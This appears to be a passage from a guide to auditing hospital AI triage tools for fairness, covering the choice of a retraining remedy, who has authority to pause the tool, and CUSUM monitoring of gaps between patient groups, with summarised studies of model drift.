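The developer retrains the model to predict whether a patient will become critically ill within three days, instead of whether the patient will be admitted. The hospital then compares the options on the next six months of patients, whose records were not used to design the correction. These patients include 300 urgent white patients and 200 urgent Black patients.

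| Option | White patients flagged | Black patients flagged | Gap | Flags per 1,000 arrivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 260 (87%) | 142 (71%) | 16 points | 170 |
| Lower threshold for everyone | 276 (92%) | 164 (82%) | 10 points | 250 |
| Thresholds by race (calculated only) | 255 (85%) | 168 (84%) | 1 point | 170 |
| New label | 264 (88%) | 170 (85%) | 3 points | 170 |

Separate thresholds by race produce the smallest gap, but they would miss five more white patients than the current model. With the new label, the model catches more patients in both groups without adding any flags. Its 3-point gap has a 95% interval from −3 to 9, so the hospital cannot yet conclude that the gap is within the tolerance.

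The hospital adopts the retrained model after checking that it does no worse for any other group. For six more months, nurses can use it only to raise a patient's urgency. The hospital will remove this restriction if the gap stays within the tolerance as more results come in, and will withdraw the model if sensitivity in any large group falls below 80%. If the developer had refused to retrain the model, the hospital should have withdrawn the original or kept the restriction permanently.

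*Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* includes a question that researchers and policymakers still have to answer, which is when a change in fairness should pause a tool. Hospitals can't wait for an answer, so before the tool goes live they should decide what conditions would justify a pause and who is responsible for making that decision. The emergency department's medical director is a sensible choice, because they can weigh the harm of keeping the tool against the disruption of switching it off. The nurse in charge of a shift should be able to pause it at once, but only the hospital's AI or patient safety committee should be able to restart it. The developer and the executive who bought the tool can advise but should not decide.

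US hospitals with 15 or more employees must also have a Section 1557 coordinator, who should receive every audit result. The department should practise triage without the tool so that staff don't hesitate to switch it off.

The hospital should keep a record of:

- the tool's version and threshold, and the dates of the visits tested
- each group's number of urgent patients, the gap, its interval and the minimum detectable effect
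- the causes the auditor checked, including which inputs and why
- the remedies considered, their results on new data, and the reasons for rejecting any
- the decision, who made it, any restriction on use, and the date of the next check

### How gaps change after an audit

A tool that passes its retest can become unfair later. In *Emerging algorithmic bias*, Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025) studied 1.7 million operations performed at US veterans' hospitals between 2013 and 2023. They trained models on the 2013 cases to predict death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days of surgery, and measured the models' performance every quarter from 2014. They left one version of each model unchanged and recalibrated another whenever its overall calibration worsened.

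The unchanged pneumonia model's accuracy fell for both Black and white patients, but it fell faster for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy for both groups but didn't close the gap. Accuracy gaps between women and men also widened in all three unchanged models. Recalibration brought that gap nearly back to its original size for readmission and partway back for death, but made no difference for pneumonia.

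A narrower gap was not always an improvement. The pneumonia model's calibration gap between women and men shrank because its predictions for men became worse. Recalibration helped men more than women, so in later years the recalibrated model had a larger gap than the unchanged one. A hospital should therefore monitor each group's results as well as the gap between groups.

The study concerns surgery, and 91% of the patients were men. The researchers also did not correct for their many comparisons, so some of the trends may be due to chance. The study is still good evidence that monitoring overall performance is not enough to keep a model fair.

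### The CUSUM chart

A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small changes that persist. Each month the auditor calculates:

New total = previous total + this month's gap − normal gap − allowance

If the result is negative, the auditor sets it to zero. The allowance stops small random variations from building up, and the chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

Suppose a large health system has about 500 urgent patients in each of two groups every month. The normal gap in sensitivity is 4 points, the allowance is 1 point and the alarm limit is 10. The true gap widens in month 5.

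| Month | Gap | Change to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | +2 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 5 | 9 | +4 | 5 |
| 6 | 8 | +3 | 8 |
| 7 | 10 | +5 | 13 (alarm) |

With this many patients, the measured gap can easily vary by 4 points from month to month, so three high months in a row are convincing, but the result for month 5 alone would not be.

Roy and colleagues tested a CUSUM chart on simulated patient streams, measuring the gap in each successive window of 1,200 patients. From the 20th window on, they made the model worse for uninsured patients and those on Medicaid (public insurance for people on low incomes). They based the alarm limit on how much the gap had varied during the first eight windows, setting it at a multiple of the standard deviation.

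| Alarm limit | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Average windows between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 41 of 48 | 1,800 patients | 59 | 10 |
| 6 standard deviations | 40 of 48 | 3,000 patients | 27 | 21 |
| 8 standard deviations | 38 of 48 | 3,400 patients | 11 | 52 |

On average, a stricter limit seems to reduce false alarms but slow detection. However, the results differed greatly between random seeds, the numbers that determine a simulation's random choices. The researchers used the same three seeds for each disease. At the middle limit, all 27 false alarms came from one seed and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. The seed with most of the misses had the most variable gap at the start. This gave it the highest alarm limit, although its shifts were already the hardest to see. Three seeds are too few to show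 how often this would happen, but a hospital should not copy another hospital's alarm settings.

Setting the normal gap incorrectly can do as much damage. If the health system's gap is usually 6 points but the auditor has set the normal gap at 4, an ordinary month adds 1 point to the total, and the chart will raise an alarm after about ten months even if nothing has changed. Roy and colleagues recommend choosing an acceptable false alarm rate in advance, setting the limit from local data, and resetting it when the population changes.

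Detection takes longer in practice than in the simulation because the auditor has to wait for outcomes. Davis and colleagues left out operations from the last quarter of 2023 to give complications time to appear. A health system that counts intensive care and deaths within 30 days, then needs another month to review charts and collect deaths recorded elsewhere, would get its figures for month 7 at the end of month 9. By then, patients would have faced the wider gap for five months.

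While the hospital waits for outcome data, it can track signals that are available sooner. Each week it can compare, by group, the share of patients flagged, the share with missing inputs and the share of recommendations that nurses override. Davis and colleagues cite a sepsis model whose alerts rose by 43% early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which led to its temporary shutdown. A hospital can detect a change like that by counting alerts, without outcome data. These signals can help it decide where to investigate, but they cannot establish whether the tool has become less fair.

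### When to audit again

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New model version or retraining | The full audit, before the new version affects care |
| New threshold | Error rates by group, and the number of flags |
| New records system or triage form | Checks for missing and wrong inputs, then error rates |
| Change in population, such as after a nearby hospital closes | Calibration and error rates by group, and the CUSUM settings |
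| Change in practice, such as new admission rules or fewer interpreters | The check of the reference standard, and the test of nurses and tool together |
| CUSUM alarm | Confirmation on more records, then the search for a cause |
| Serious incident or several similar complaints | Case review at once |
| A year with none of these | The main comparisons and the legal check |

Small hospitals will rarely have enough urgent patients for a useful CUSUM chart, so they depend more on the other events and on case review. If a hospital uses a language model that runs on a supplier's servers, its contract should also require the supplier to report every version change, because the supplier can otherwise replace the model without anyone at the hospital noticing.
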